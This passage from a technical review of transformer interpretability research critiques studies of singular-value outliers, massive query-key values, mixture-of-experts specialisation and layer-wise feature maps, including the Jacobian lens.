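| LLaMA-3-8B, shared K and V | 1,535 (90.1%) | 341 (75.4%) | 219 (43.1%) | 1,490 (86.2%) |
| Mistral-7B, shared K and V | 1,511 (87.5%) | 341 (74.7%) | 212 (43.6%) | 1,450 (84.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared K and V | 1,324 (89.0%) | 170 (68.8%) | 73 (25.7%) | 1,290 (85.6%) |

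Dewage and colleagues concluded that the query matrix has the most learned structure in most models. They also concluded that sharing keys and values spreads the value matrix's structure over many singular values instead of concentrating it in a few.

But more than a third of the singular values in LLaMA-2-7B count as outliers, which is suspicious for a test meant to pick out exceptions. For a square matrix, the formula sets the threshold for s² at twice the median. In a random square matrix, about 31% of the singular values exceed this threshold, and they carry about 72% of the energy.

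The variance formula would be correct if the median lay at the midpoint of the range. In a random square matrix, small squared singular values are much more common than large ones, so the median is only about a third of the midpoint and the threshold comes out three times too low. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is approximate but call the difference slight. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) also uses the median singular value, but with a coefficient calculated for each matrix shape. It notes that the largest singular value of pure noise lies at the upper edge of the range, so a correct threshold leaves almost no noise singular values above it.

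The next table compares the reported figures with those for random matrices of the same shape, assuming the standard edge.

| Matrix | Singular values above threshold | Same for random matrix | Energy above threshold | Same for random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, Q | 37% | 31% | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, V | 34% | 31% | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, K | 33% | 13% | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, V | 21% | 13% | 43% | 25% |
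| Qwen2.5-0.5B, V | 10% | 9% | 16% | 15% |

Comparison with a random matrix reverses the conclusion about shared value matrices in the LLaMA models. The count for V falls from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, but the count for a random matrix falls proportionally more, from about 1,290 to about 140. V therefore exceeds the random level by about 8% in LLaMA-2-7B and about 60% in LLaMA-3-8B. The two models also differ in their training, so sharing may not be the cause. In the smallest Qwen model, V is barely distinguishable from noise by this measure.

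In LLaMA-3-8B, K has more outliers than V, and much more of its energy is in them. This difference is more trustworthy than the one between Q and K, because K and V have the same shape. Q has more outliers than K because it is four times larger.

### What the ablations can show

To test whether the outliers matter, Dewage and colleagues set them to zero in all four attention matrices of Mistral-7B. They measured accuracy on two tests where guessing gives 25%. It fell from 81.4% to 25.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 62.7% to 26.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

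For comparison, they removed randomly chosen singular values below the threshold, though in other models. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing as many of these values as the model had outliers lowered HellaSwag from 76.0% to 71.0% and MMLU from 45.8% to 32.9%. In LLaMA-1-7B, removing three quarters as many lowered HellaSwag by only 0.7 points and MMLU by 6 points.

The outlier and random removals delete the same number of singular values but different amounts of energy. The outliers in Mistral-7B carry 75 to 88% of the energy of Q, K and O, and 44% of V's, while the random removal in LLaMA-2-7B took out about 7 to 12% of each matrix's energy. Deleting most of a matrix's energy would probably ruin a model whether or not the deleted part was special. A fairer control would remove the same amount of energy from the same model.

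One result does not fit the idea that the outliers hold most of the important information. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing 7,013 singular values from below the threshold in V lowered MMLU from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is chance, while removing 47,676 from O lowered it only to 60.6%. So V contains something important below the threshold, though four query heads also share each value matrix, so damaging one affects all four. But the removal from V lowered HellaSwag only to 64.9% and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, only from 81.2% to 77.9%. MMLU is usually scored by the letter of the option the model chooses, so the model may have lost more of its ability to match letters to answers than of its knowledge. The drop was about the same in every subject, which fits this explanation. The result also comes from a single random choice of singular values, and another might do less damage.

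Dewage and colleagues also removed individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero, again in LLaMA-3-8B.

| Matrix | Weights removed | Drop in MMLU | Drop per 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 883,337 | 17.2 points | 1.9 points |
| K | 234,239 | 21.8 points | 9.3 points |
| V | 98,866 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |

They describe K as the most critical per parameter, followed by Q and then, far behind, V. Per weight removed, however, V ranks above Q. Each weight in K or V serves four query heads, and dividing their per-weight figures by four to account for this gives about 2.3 points for K and 1.2 for V, so most of K's apparent advantage over Q disappears. No experiment removed the same number of ordinary weights, so we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to removing large weights.

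A separate table in the paper is labeled as counting these large weights, but its figures are the counts of spectral outliers. LLaMA-2-7B averages 1,518.7 spectral outliers per layer in Q, or about 48,598 over 32 layers, and the table lists 48,599. For Q in LLaMA-3-8B, the table lists 49,133, while the ablation's count of large weights is 883,337. The claim that Q and O hold about 85 to 93% of the large weights in models with shared keys and values therefore has no support. By the ablation's counts, large weights make up about 0.16% of Q, 0.17% of K and 0.07% of V, all far more than the 0.006% expected if the weights followed a normal distribution.

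### Coordinates that stand out in many layers

In a third measurement, which doesn't depend on singular values, Dewage and colleagues computed the length of each residual stream coordinate's column in Q, K and V and of its row in O. They flagged coordinates more than four standard deviations above the average, and called a coordinate persistent if they flagged it in the same kind of matrix in at least three layers.

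In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, but in the query matrices of only three layers and the key matrices of only two. Coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the output matrices of 13, the key matrices of 12 and the value matrix of one. Other models also have a coordinate that stands out in the output matrices of all or most layers. It is coordinate 3840 in every layer of LLaMA-1-7B, 588 in every layer of RoBERTa, and 4055 in 30 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B.

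| Persistent coordinates in | BERT-base | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 | 33 | 87 |
| K | 7 | 52 | 98 |
| V | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| O | 2 | 17 | 43 |
| Any of the four | 11 | 54 | 164 |

These counts are too high to be due to chance. If the lengths varied randomly, a coordinate would almost never cross the threshold in three layers, let alone 32. The repetition across layers makes this the paper's most convincing finding.

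Dewage and colleagues interpret the coordinates as privileged channels through which layers communicate, and suggest that the persistent ones in O carry features that attention keeps updating. The weights alone don't show this, because large rows in O also occur at outlier dimensions, which seem to control scale more than they carry content. Large columns in Q and K may partly compensate for very small normalisation gains on the same coordinates, and the method as described doesn't fold those gains into the weights first.

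A flagged row may also be only slightly longer than the others. In a random matrix of width 4,096, row lengths vary by only about 1%, so a row 4 or 5% longer than average would be flagged. Reporting the lengths, and setting each coordinate to its average over many texts, would help show whether these coordinates carry information or control scale.

### A better random baseline

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) made the same kind of comparison for BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, but calculated the variance from each matrix's actual entries, which avoids the mistake with the median. In the middle layers the paper examined most closely, Q, K and V had clear outliers, while O stayed inside the random range.

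They also checked whether the outliers correspond to anything in the activations. For each matrix, they compared the directions along which its inputs vary most with its input-side singular vectors. The overlap was strong for vectors whose singular values fell outside the random range and much weaker for those inside it. O showed almost no overlap in these layers, though it showed some in another layer of Pythia. During Pythia's training, O gained some overlap by step 1,000 and then lost it, while the overlap for Q, K and V kept growing.

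By this measure, the output matrix O seems to change less than the other attention matrices, but it may still be important and have non-random structure. For example, coordinate 1512 can stand out in every layer while the singular values still look random, because a single row that is slightly longer than the others is too weak to produce an outlier among them.

In Pythia, the MLP up and down matrices unexpectedly had outlier singular values below the random range as well as above it. Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. But in the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle, even though it took away the least energy.

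Small singular values in MLP matrices can be learned because these matrices are not square. In a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, all singular values start well above zero, so training can distinguish a direction by shrinking its singular value. In Llama, the gate and up matrices also showed overlap at small singular values, but the down matrix did not. A feature search that examines only the leading singular vectors of an MLP matrix would miss these directions.

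Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, compared matrices with one another instead of with noise. They took the 16 largest singular values of each of the 112 attention and MLP matrices in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, normalised them, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the matrices into two groups. All the Q and K matrices fell into one group, while all the V matrices and most of the O, up and down matrices fell into the other. K and V have the same shape in this model, so shape can't explain why they separated.

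Both studies find a difference between matrix types, but neither measures what the matrices contain. Analyzing whole matrices also misses differences between heads. A personal research post, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, compares the combined query-key matrix of each head in GPT-2 with simulated products of random matrices. Most heads spread their strength over nearly as many directions as the random products do, but some heads in early layers have one or two dominant directions. Heads in larger models tended to concentrate their strength in fewer directions.

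### Massive values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors that the Q, K and V matrices produce in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. For each entry of a head's query vector, they computed the norm over all tokens in the text, and called the entry massive if its norm was more than five times the average for that head. They did the same for keys and values. Query and key vectors had massive entries in similar places across many heads, but value vectors did not.

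Massive values are different from the massive activations of the residual stream. A massive value is an entry in a head's query or key vector, so it corresponds to a row of the Q or K matrix. A massive activation is in a coordinate of the residual stream, which corresponds to a column of those matrices.

Its place within the head is informative because of rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use to represent word order. RoPE divides a query or key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on their relative position, not their absolute positions. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) explains that the early pairs rotate quickly and distinguish nearby tokens, while the late pairs rotate slowly and represent long distances.

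In a head with 128 entries and the original settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens. Over 4,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only about 26 degrees, so a query and key that match in this pair still match when they are far apart. In the fastest pair, the same match becomes a mismatch three tokens later.

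Jin and colleagues found the massive values in the slow pairs. They appeared in every model tested that uses RoPE, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, and in none of the models without it, such as GPT-2 and OPT. The pattern was much the same before and after the rotation, so the learned projections produce it, and RoPE's influence must come through training. But the two groups of models differ in many other ways, so training one model with and without RoPE would be a stronger test of the cause.

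The team tested what massive values do by replacing them with the average of the whole query or key tensor while the model processed the prompt. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Unchanged | Massive values replaced | Other values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a passkey in a short text | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
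| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

Jin and colleagues concluded that massive values matter for using information in the prompt, and much less for recalling facts from training. In another experiment, prompts made false statements about cities, such as that New York had become a British city. The unmodified models then answered questions about these cities no better than chance, while the models with disrupted massive values did better, as if they had ignored the false statements. This fits the role of queries and keys in attention, since a head that can't match them can't find the relevant part of a prompt.

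The two kinds of knowledge are less cleanly divided than the conclusion suggests. Guessing would give 50% on the film reviews, so a score of 11% means the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its output also became very repetitive. Recall of facts about art fell by almost 30 points. The other tasks involve longer prompts or several steps of reasoning, so they may simply give a damaged model more chances to go wrong than the short factual questions do.

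It is also unclear from the norm whether a massive value carries information about the text, because an entry can have a large norm either by varying with the content or by being large and nearly constant. Replacing each entry with its own average would distinguish the two. Models kept working when massive activations were replaced this way, but Jin and colleagues used a single average for the whole tensor, which also removes each entry's constant part.

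Some heads depend mainly on position. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues studied heads that attend to the token a fixed distance back. These heads kept the pattern on prompts unlike the training data, so Q and K can hold positional rules for attention that depend little on the text's content.

### Do experts specialise by subject or by token?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small matrix called the router scores the layer's small MLPs, called experts, for each token. The layer then adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring few, in proportion to their routing weights. Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialize by subject, such as medicine or code. Some found experts that preferred certain subjects, while others found that the choice of expert depended mostly on the token itself or on syntax.

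Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each was highly active. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. This task is narrower than a topic such as mathematics or LaTeX, but broader than a single token.

They also trained probes on single neurons for 58 concepts in 12 models. The best neuron in a mixture-of-experts model usually identified a concept better than the best neuron in an ordinary model, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. But this comparison favours experts in two ways. The team tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, which makes the task easier, and chose the best expert from every layer, which gives these models more chances to succeed.

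In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion by studying the router. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment.

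Lasy and colleagues infer that each expert handles many unrelated, fine-grained topics. They suggest that this limits interference, as in superposition, because unrelated topics rarely occur together. Training also pushes the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts. If a batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

The number of clusters is weaker evidence for mixed experts than they claim. They say a subject specialist should have all its features in one cluster, but with 50 clusters, a medical expert could easily cover several, such as anatomy, diseases and drugs. The count of 11 is also well below the 16.6 expected by chance, so an expert's topics are related to some degree. Descriptions based on several features did predict routing better than descriptions based on tokens, scoring 0.49 against 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b.

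Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of subject and token in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They measured individual neurons inside the experts of six models and scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, which is its activation times its expert's routing weight times the length of its write direction. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each type of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese.

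Two samples of the same type shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different types shared 15 to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Tokens that occur in every type of text accounted for some of the sharing between types. But when Zhou and colleagues compared only those tokens, most of the gap between same-type and different-type samples remained. Which neurons matter therefore depends on the subject of the surrounding text as well as on the token.

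Among neurons selected for only one type of text, 66 to 83% were in 13 to 23% of the experts. The router also sent these experts a larger share of tokens from that type, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts processed other types too. An expert can therefore be partly specialized, which would explain why studies of whole experts disagreed.

When Zhou and colleagues compared free-form text with multiple-choice questions of the same content or language, only 35% of the top neurons were the same on average. Format therefore matters a great deal, as well as subject, and some of what looks like medical specialisation may come from the style of the medical texts.

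In mixture-of-expert models, the routing method may also affect what information each expert holds. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which routing each token separately often produced experts for shallow syntax, while routing a whole sequence to one expert encouraged specialisation by topic.

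## In which layers do features appear?

Several of the results so far differed between early and late layers. Researchers have also mapped particular features across all the layers of a model. The maps agree on some broad patterns, but they often measure different things, such as where a feature can be decoded, where it is written and where it is needed, and these can be different layers.

### How researchers map features over depth

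The oldest method is to train a separate probe for a property on the residual stream after each layer and plot the probes' accuracy against depth. This shows where the property is decodable. Probes need labelled examples, so they can find only properties that someone has labelled.

The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix U to the stream h after a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

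logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to the activations after an intermediate layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. If "French" ranks first after layer 20 of 32, the word is already decodable there. Like projecting weights onto the vocabulary, this often gives meaningless lists in early layers. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a linear map for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

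Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at every layer produces a list of candidate features for each layer. An SAE trained on the residual stream finds directions that can be decoded at that layer, even if an earlier layer wrote them. An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output finds what that layer adds, which is closer to showing where the model writes a feature.

Separate SAEs leave someone to work out which features in layer 10 correspond to which in layer 11. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learn a single list for several layers. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, a crosscoder computes

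z = ReLU(Σ E_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

where the sum runs over the layers, and reconstructs each h_ℓ as D_ℓ z. A feature has one strength for all layers but a different direction, a column of D_ℓ, at each. The column's length shows how strongly the feature appears in that layer. Lengths of 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.9 over four layers would describe a feature that emerges in the third and persists in the fourth. In the 2024 work most features peaked in one layer, and many faded only gradually on either side of it.

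| Method | What it finds at a layer | Sense of "located" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | whether a classifier can predict a labelled property | decodable |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | which tokens one can read from the stream | decodable |
| SAE on the residual stream | directions that recur in the stream | decodable |
| SAE on an MLP layer's output | directions that the layer adds | written |
| Crosscoder | the direction and size of a shared feature | decodable |
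| Ablation, patching | whether the answer changes | needed |

Researchers can also split the weight matrices themselves into learned parts and count the parts in each layer, which maps weights instead of activations.

### The pipeline in BERT

In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues probed BERT for the steps that older language software carried out in sequence, such as labelling parts of speech, parsing the sentence, and working out which words refer to the same person. On average, the information for these steps became available in roughly that order, from lower layers to higher ones. Syntax was concentrated in particular layers, while information about meaning was spread across more of them. The same year, Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues reported surface properties in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers, and meaning in the upper layers.

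This became the standard account of how features are ordered across transformer layers, though it was based on what probes could decode from one family of models, trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Tenney's group also found that the order could reverse on individual sentences, when later words resolved an earlier ambiguity.

### Word identity and inflection

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer probing on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They probed for a word's lexeme, which is the base word that "walk" and "walked" share, and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

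In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-like models and least steeply in large models that predict the next token. It also fell steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Probes could identify inflection at every depth, with about 90 to 100% accuracy in English and 80 to 90% in Turkish.

Li and Subramani also ran the random-label control, which gives each word form one random label. Accuracy on inflection exceeded this control by 40 to 60 percentage points, but accuracy on lexemes barely exceeded it at any depth. They take this as a sign that the early lexeme results reflect surface correlations. However, the control is a poor fit for lexemes. A probe that can recognise "walked" can learn its random label about as easily as it can learn that the base word is "walk", so the gap between lexeme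 and control accuracy would be small even if the activations identified every word perfectly.

They also found that in the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme from attention outputs only about 20 to 40% of the time, compared with 60 to 90% from the stream. This fits a simple account in which the embedding writes the word's identity into the stream, which carries it forward until later layers gradually overwrite it. The fall in accuracy could also be because there are far more lexemes than inflections, and rare lexemes account for most errors.

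These results don't show whether the models use inflection at all of these depths. The team also shifted activations from one inflection towards another, for example from "-ed" to "-ing". They counted a shift as successful if their own probe's prediction changed, which it usually did, so the test gives little evidence about the effect on the model's output.

### Properties of meaning

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties that psychologists have measured for thousands of words, such as how common a word is, how concrete it is, and how pleasant people find it. On average, probe performance peaked in earlier layers for word frequency than for concreteness or emotional tone, both in BERT-like models and in newer ones such as Qwen3-32B. The order in which the properties peaked correlated between every pair of models, with coefficients all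 above 0.3 and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type.

No property was most decodable in the final layer after the score of a probe trained on shuffled ratings was subtracted. In next-token prediction models, fewer than 1% of the best-scoring layers were in the last fifth of the network.

The differences between the other layers were much smaller. When Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged a word's activations over 50 sentences, most layers reached 80 to 90% of the best score. To summarise these curves, they computed a centre of mass, which weights each layer's depth by how far its score exceeds the lowest-scoring layer's. This measure can suggest that a property is concentrated at one depth even when its scores barely differ between layers. Suppose a property scores 0.50 at 20% of depth, 0.50 at 50% and 0.52 at 90%. Its centre of mass is 90%, although a probe can read it almost equally well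 at all three depths.

How the team presented the words also affected the maps, about as much as the choice of model did. Words on their own gave later and sharper peaks than words in sentences. It is therefore fair to say that frequency comes before emotion on average, but not that emotion is in a particular layer, such as layer 20.

### Features for particular languages

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features tied to one language in Llama 3.2 1B. They used public SAEs trained on the MLP output of every layer, each with about 131,000 features, or about two million in all, and tested them on texts in 15 languages.

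A feature counted as specific to French, for example, if it met three conditions:

- it was active on more than 10% of tokens in the French texts
- it was active somewhere in at least 98% of those texts
- in every other language, it was active less than half as often

Only 540 features passed, about one in 3,900, and most were in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, while those shared by nine to fifteen languages were in the early to middle layers.

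This suggests that the model converts text into a form common to many languages, processes it, and converts the result back into one language. Andrylie and colleagues interpret it that way, following earlier work on neurons. Projecting the features onto the vocabulary also seemed to support this interpretation, because features from early layers promoted generic tokens and features from later layers promoted tokens in their own language. But vocabulary projection is unreliable in early layers, so an early French feature might produce a list of generic tokens for that reason alone.

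Interventions give better evidence. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could switch freely generated text to that language. These experiments changed many features in many layers at once, so they show that the features matter as a set, but not which layer matters most.

The count of 540 also depends on the thresholds. A feature for a grammatical construction that appears in half of French texts would fail the 98% rule, even if it were specific to French. The count therefore includes features that broadly indicate a text's language, but leaves out most of what the model represents about that language.

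### SAEs on untrained transformers

An SAE will return a list of features for any set of activations, including those of an untrained network. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. On common measures, including automated tests of how well a feature's description predicts when it is active, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs from the trained models.

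SAE features from a random transformer can get high interpretability scores because the text itself has structure, and the SAE finds some of it even when the transformer has added none. The residual stream still contains the embedding of the current token, and the random layers turn the same token into similar activations each time. The SAE can therefore learn a feature for each common token. A language model will describe such a feature as "the word 'and'", and that description will predict the feature's activity almost perfectly.

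Random networks can pass automated tests of interpretability, so interpretable features at layer 12 are not evidence that the layer has learned anything. The features of Andrylie and colleagues had median scores of 0.75 and 0.76 on two tests of this kind, where guessing gives 0.5. Those scores are normal for SAE features. A feature that responds to Thai characters would also be easy to find in an untrained model. The steering results are stronger evidence of learning, because steering cannot make an untrained model write fluent Thai.

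SAE features in trained models may still be meaningful despite the results of the random-network control. Heap et al. found that features from random networks mostly respond to single tokens, while trained networks also have features that respond to many different tokens with something in common. Counting these more abstract features at each layer, in both the trained model and a randomised copy, would show where features appear more convincingly than counting all interpretable features.

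### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which presents a map based on the effects of activations rather than on what a classifier can decode. They wanted to find the directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later in the text.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If one changes the stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t, the final stream changes at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size and direction of this change for every small change one could make. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

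J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The lens then treats J_ℓ as a replacement for all the remaining layers:

J-lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix. The two can give different results when later layers change a feature's direction. Suppose a two-dimensional stream represents "spider" along (1, 0) in a middle layer, and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the direction the unembedding reads as "spider". The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, and the J-lens gives it 1. But if later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) in half of all texts and into (0, −1) in the other half, the average is zero and the J-lens also gives "spider" a score of 0.

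The tuned lens also learns a matrix per layer, but by regression on the model's final output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the J-lens is derived from the model's own local behaviour and isn't fitted to a decoding objective. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a tuned lens can output "8" before the model has computed it, because the lens can learn that similar activations usually precede "8". The J-lens is more likely to show "spider".

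### A band of middle layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Below about layer 38, the lens's word lists were mostly noise. From about 38 to 92, they contained words for what the model was working on, which often appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. After about 92, they contained the next token instead. When the model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to evaluate 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

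The researchers call the content of this band the J-space. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that raises its score. The J-space contains every vector formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace with its own coordinates. There are more tokens than dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together may span the entire stream.

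Several statistics of the lens changed at the edges of the band, including how concentrated its lists were on a few tokens and how many positions in a row the same word ranked first. These statistics all depend on the lens, so a lens that failed in early layers would produce the same lower edge. The team therefore ran a test without the lens, replacing a word in a sentence with a mixture of two country names' embeddings and varying the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly at some proportion. Something in the model does change at that depth, although early layers could still hold word-like content that the lens can't detect.

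The J-space explained at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer, after subtracting what random directions would explain, but it had a large effect on the model's answers. The team split the vector for a concept such as "soccer" into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. When they swapped one concept for another using only the part inside the J-space, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

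Part of this result follows from the method, since the lens picks out directions that raise the scores of words. The experiments on intermediate steps are more informative. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" in the question about webs changed the answer from "8" to "6". Removing the strongest J-lens directions from the band reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but barely reduced accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. So the model needs these directions in the middle layers for only some tasks.

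### Why a small share of variance can matter

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the average Jacobian favours. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the averaged response is a product of three numbers:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The factor ρ_τ is close to 1 if the response is similar at all later token positions, and ρ_c is close to 1 if it is similar across texts. The lens therefore favours features with a strong, lasting and consistent effect, such as the topic of a document. It misses features whose effects depend heavily on context, such as the spider feature that later layers turn in opposite directions.

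None of the three factors measures how much the activations vary along v. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has variance 99 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and only the second affects the output. The Jacobian picks out the second coordinate, which has 1% of the variance. If the variances were swapped, it would pick out the same coordinate, which would then have 99%. The 10% figure therefore doesn't indicate how important the J-space is.

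### Attempts to replicate the band

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda reports a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts. The layers divided less cleanly in this model, into two or three overlapping bands instead of one middle block. Experiments on multilingual prompts and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On multi-step questions, replacing the answer had more effect than replacing the intermediate step, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

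The J-lens failed more completely on GPT-2. In an independent test with 60 prompts, the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on more data didn't help. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task closer to its purpose.

This result weakens the claim that the J-lens is a general improvement on the logit lens. It is less informative about the band, because recovering the next token is a poor test of a tool meant to show intermediate steps. In Anthropic's results, the J-lens rarely predicted the next token before the final layers. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Massive activations at the first token may have distorted the average and caused some of the gap. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the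 correct token's typical rank in early layers from about 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens stayed far ahead. Nobody has shown that models as small as GPT-2 have a J-space.

### Where a small model writes its answer

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied why the middle layers are hard to read with the logit lens. Oskin trained nine small models, each with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, from different random starts on about 9 billion tokens of web text. Four were unusable, so the averages below come from the other five.

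Oskin took the vector that each attention and MLP layer added to the residual stream, passed it through the final normalisation and the unembedding, and measured the angle between the result and the model's final token scores. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees for every attention layer. For MLP layers, it was about 85 degrees through most of the model and fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

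An angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. These vectors can also still promote particular words through the unembedding, although Oskin sometimes suggests that the unembedding ignores them. For example, a vector that strongly promotes "spider" can be perpendicular to final scores that favour "8". The result is therefore compatible with the J-lens lists, which contain readable words from middle layers that differ from the final answer.

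Oskin tested the effect of these angles by turning the value vectors in each attention head towards the output directions and comparing the increase in loss with that from a random turn of the same size. Turning towards the output raised the loss 64 times as much at 10 degrees and 84 times as much at 20 degrees. At 40 degrees the ratio dropped to 16, because a random turn that large also ruins the model.

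The damage came from mixing tokens. When each position kept its own turned value vector instead of receiving a weighted average from other positions, turning towards the output was only 1.05 and 1.14 times as harmful as a random turn. In the earlier example about Marie, if the values at "Lyon" contained a guess about the word after "Lyon", attention would copy that guess to "speaks", where it doesn't belong. Keeping the values away from the output directions prevents this. MLP layers don't mix tokens, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them. Oskin suggests that they write in the same directions because they work on the content attention has put there.

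According to the logit lens, the final prediction appeared late. It ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, and at 39% of positions only in the last layer. It also seemed to be new content rather than a rotation of earlier content. The best single rotation explained only 38% of the change over the last layers, and the residual stream grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation can't cause. The last few MLP layers contributed nearly all of the correct token's score, and attention contributed almost nothing directly. But attention supplied information that the MLP layers used, so these direct contributions don't show which components worked out the answer.

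### Forcing the answer to appear earlier

Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the final answer. When the penalty required each layer's full prediction to match the final one, quality fell steadily as the penalty grew. When it only required the angle to the final answer to be small, the models that trained successfully were nearly as good as normal ones. Oddly, their MLP layers contributed a very large amount towards the answer, and attention contributed almost as much against it. The middle of the network also used about 14 effective dimensions instead of 25, measured by the participation ratio of the activations.

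A small model can do without the usual arrangement, at least on the study's benchmarks. The experiment supports the idea that attention has to be kept from blurring the prediction, since most of the forced models' output served to cancel something.

The directions that models use in their middle layers appear to be arbitrary. Oskin aligned two models from different random starts by their output directions, then compared the directions of their concepts. The concept directions in the two models were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of one model. This result agrees with the rotation argument but comes from a single pair of models.

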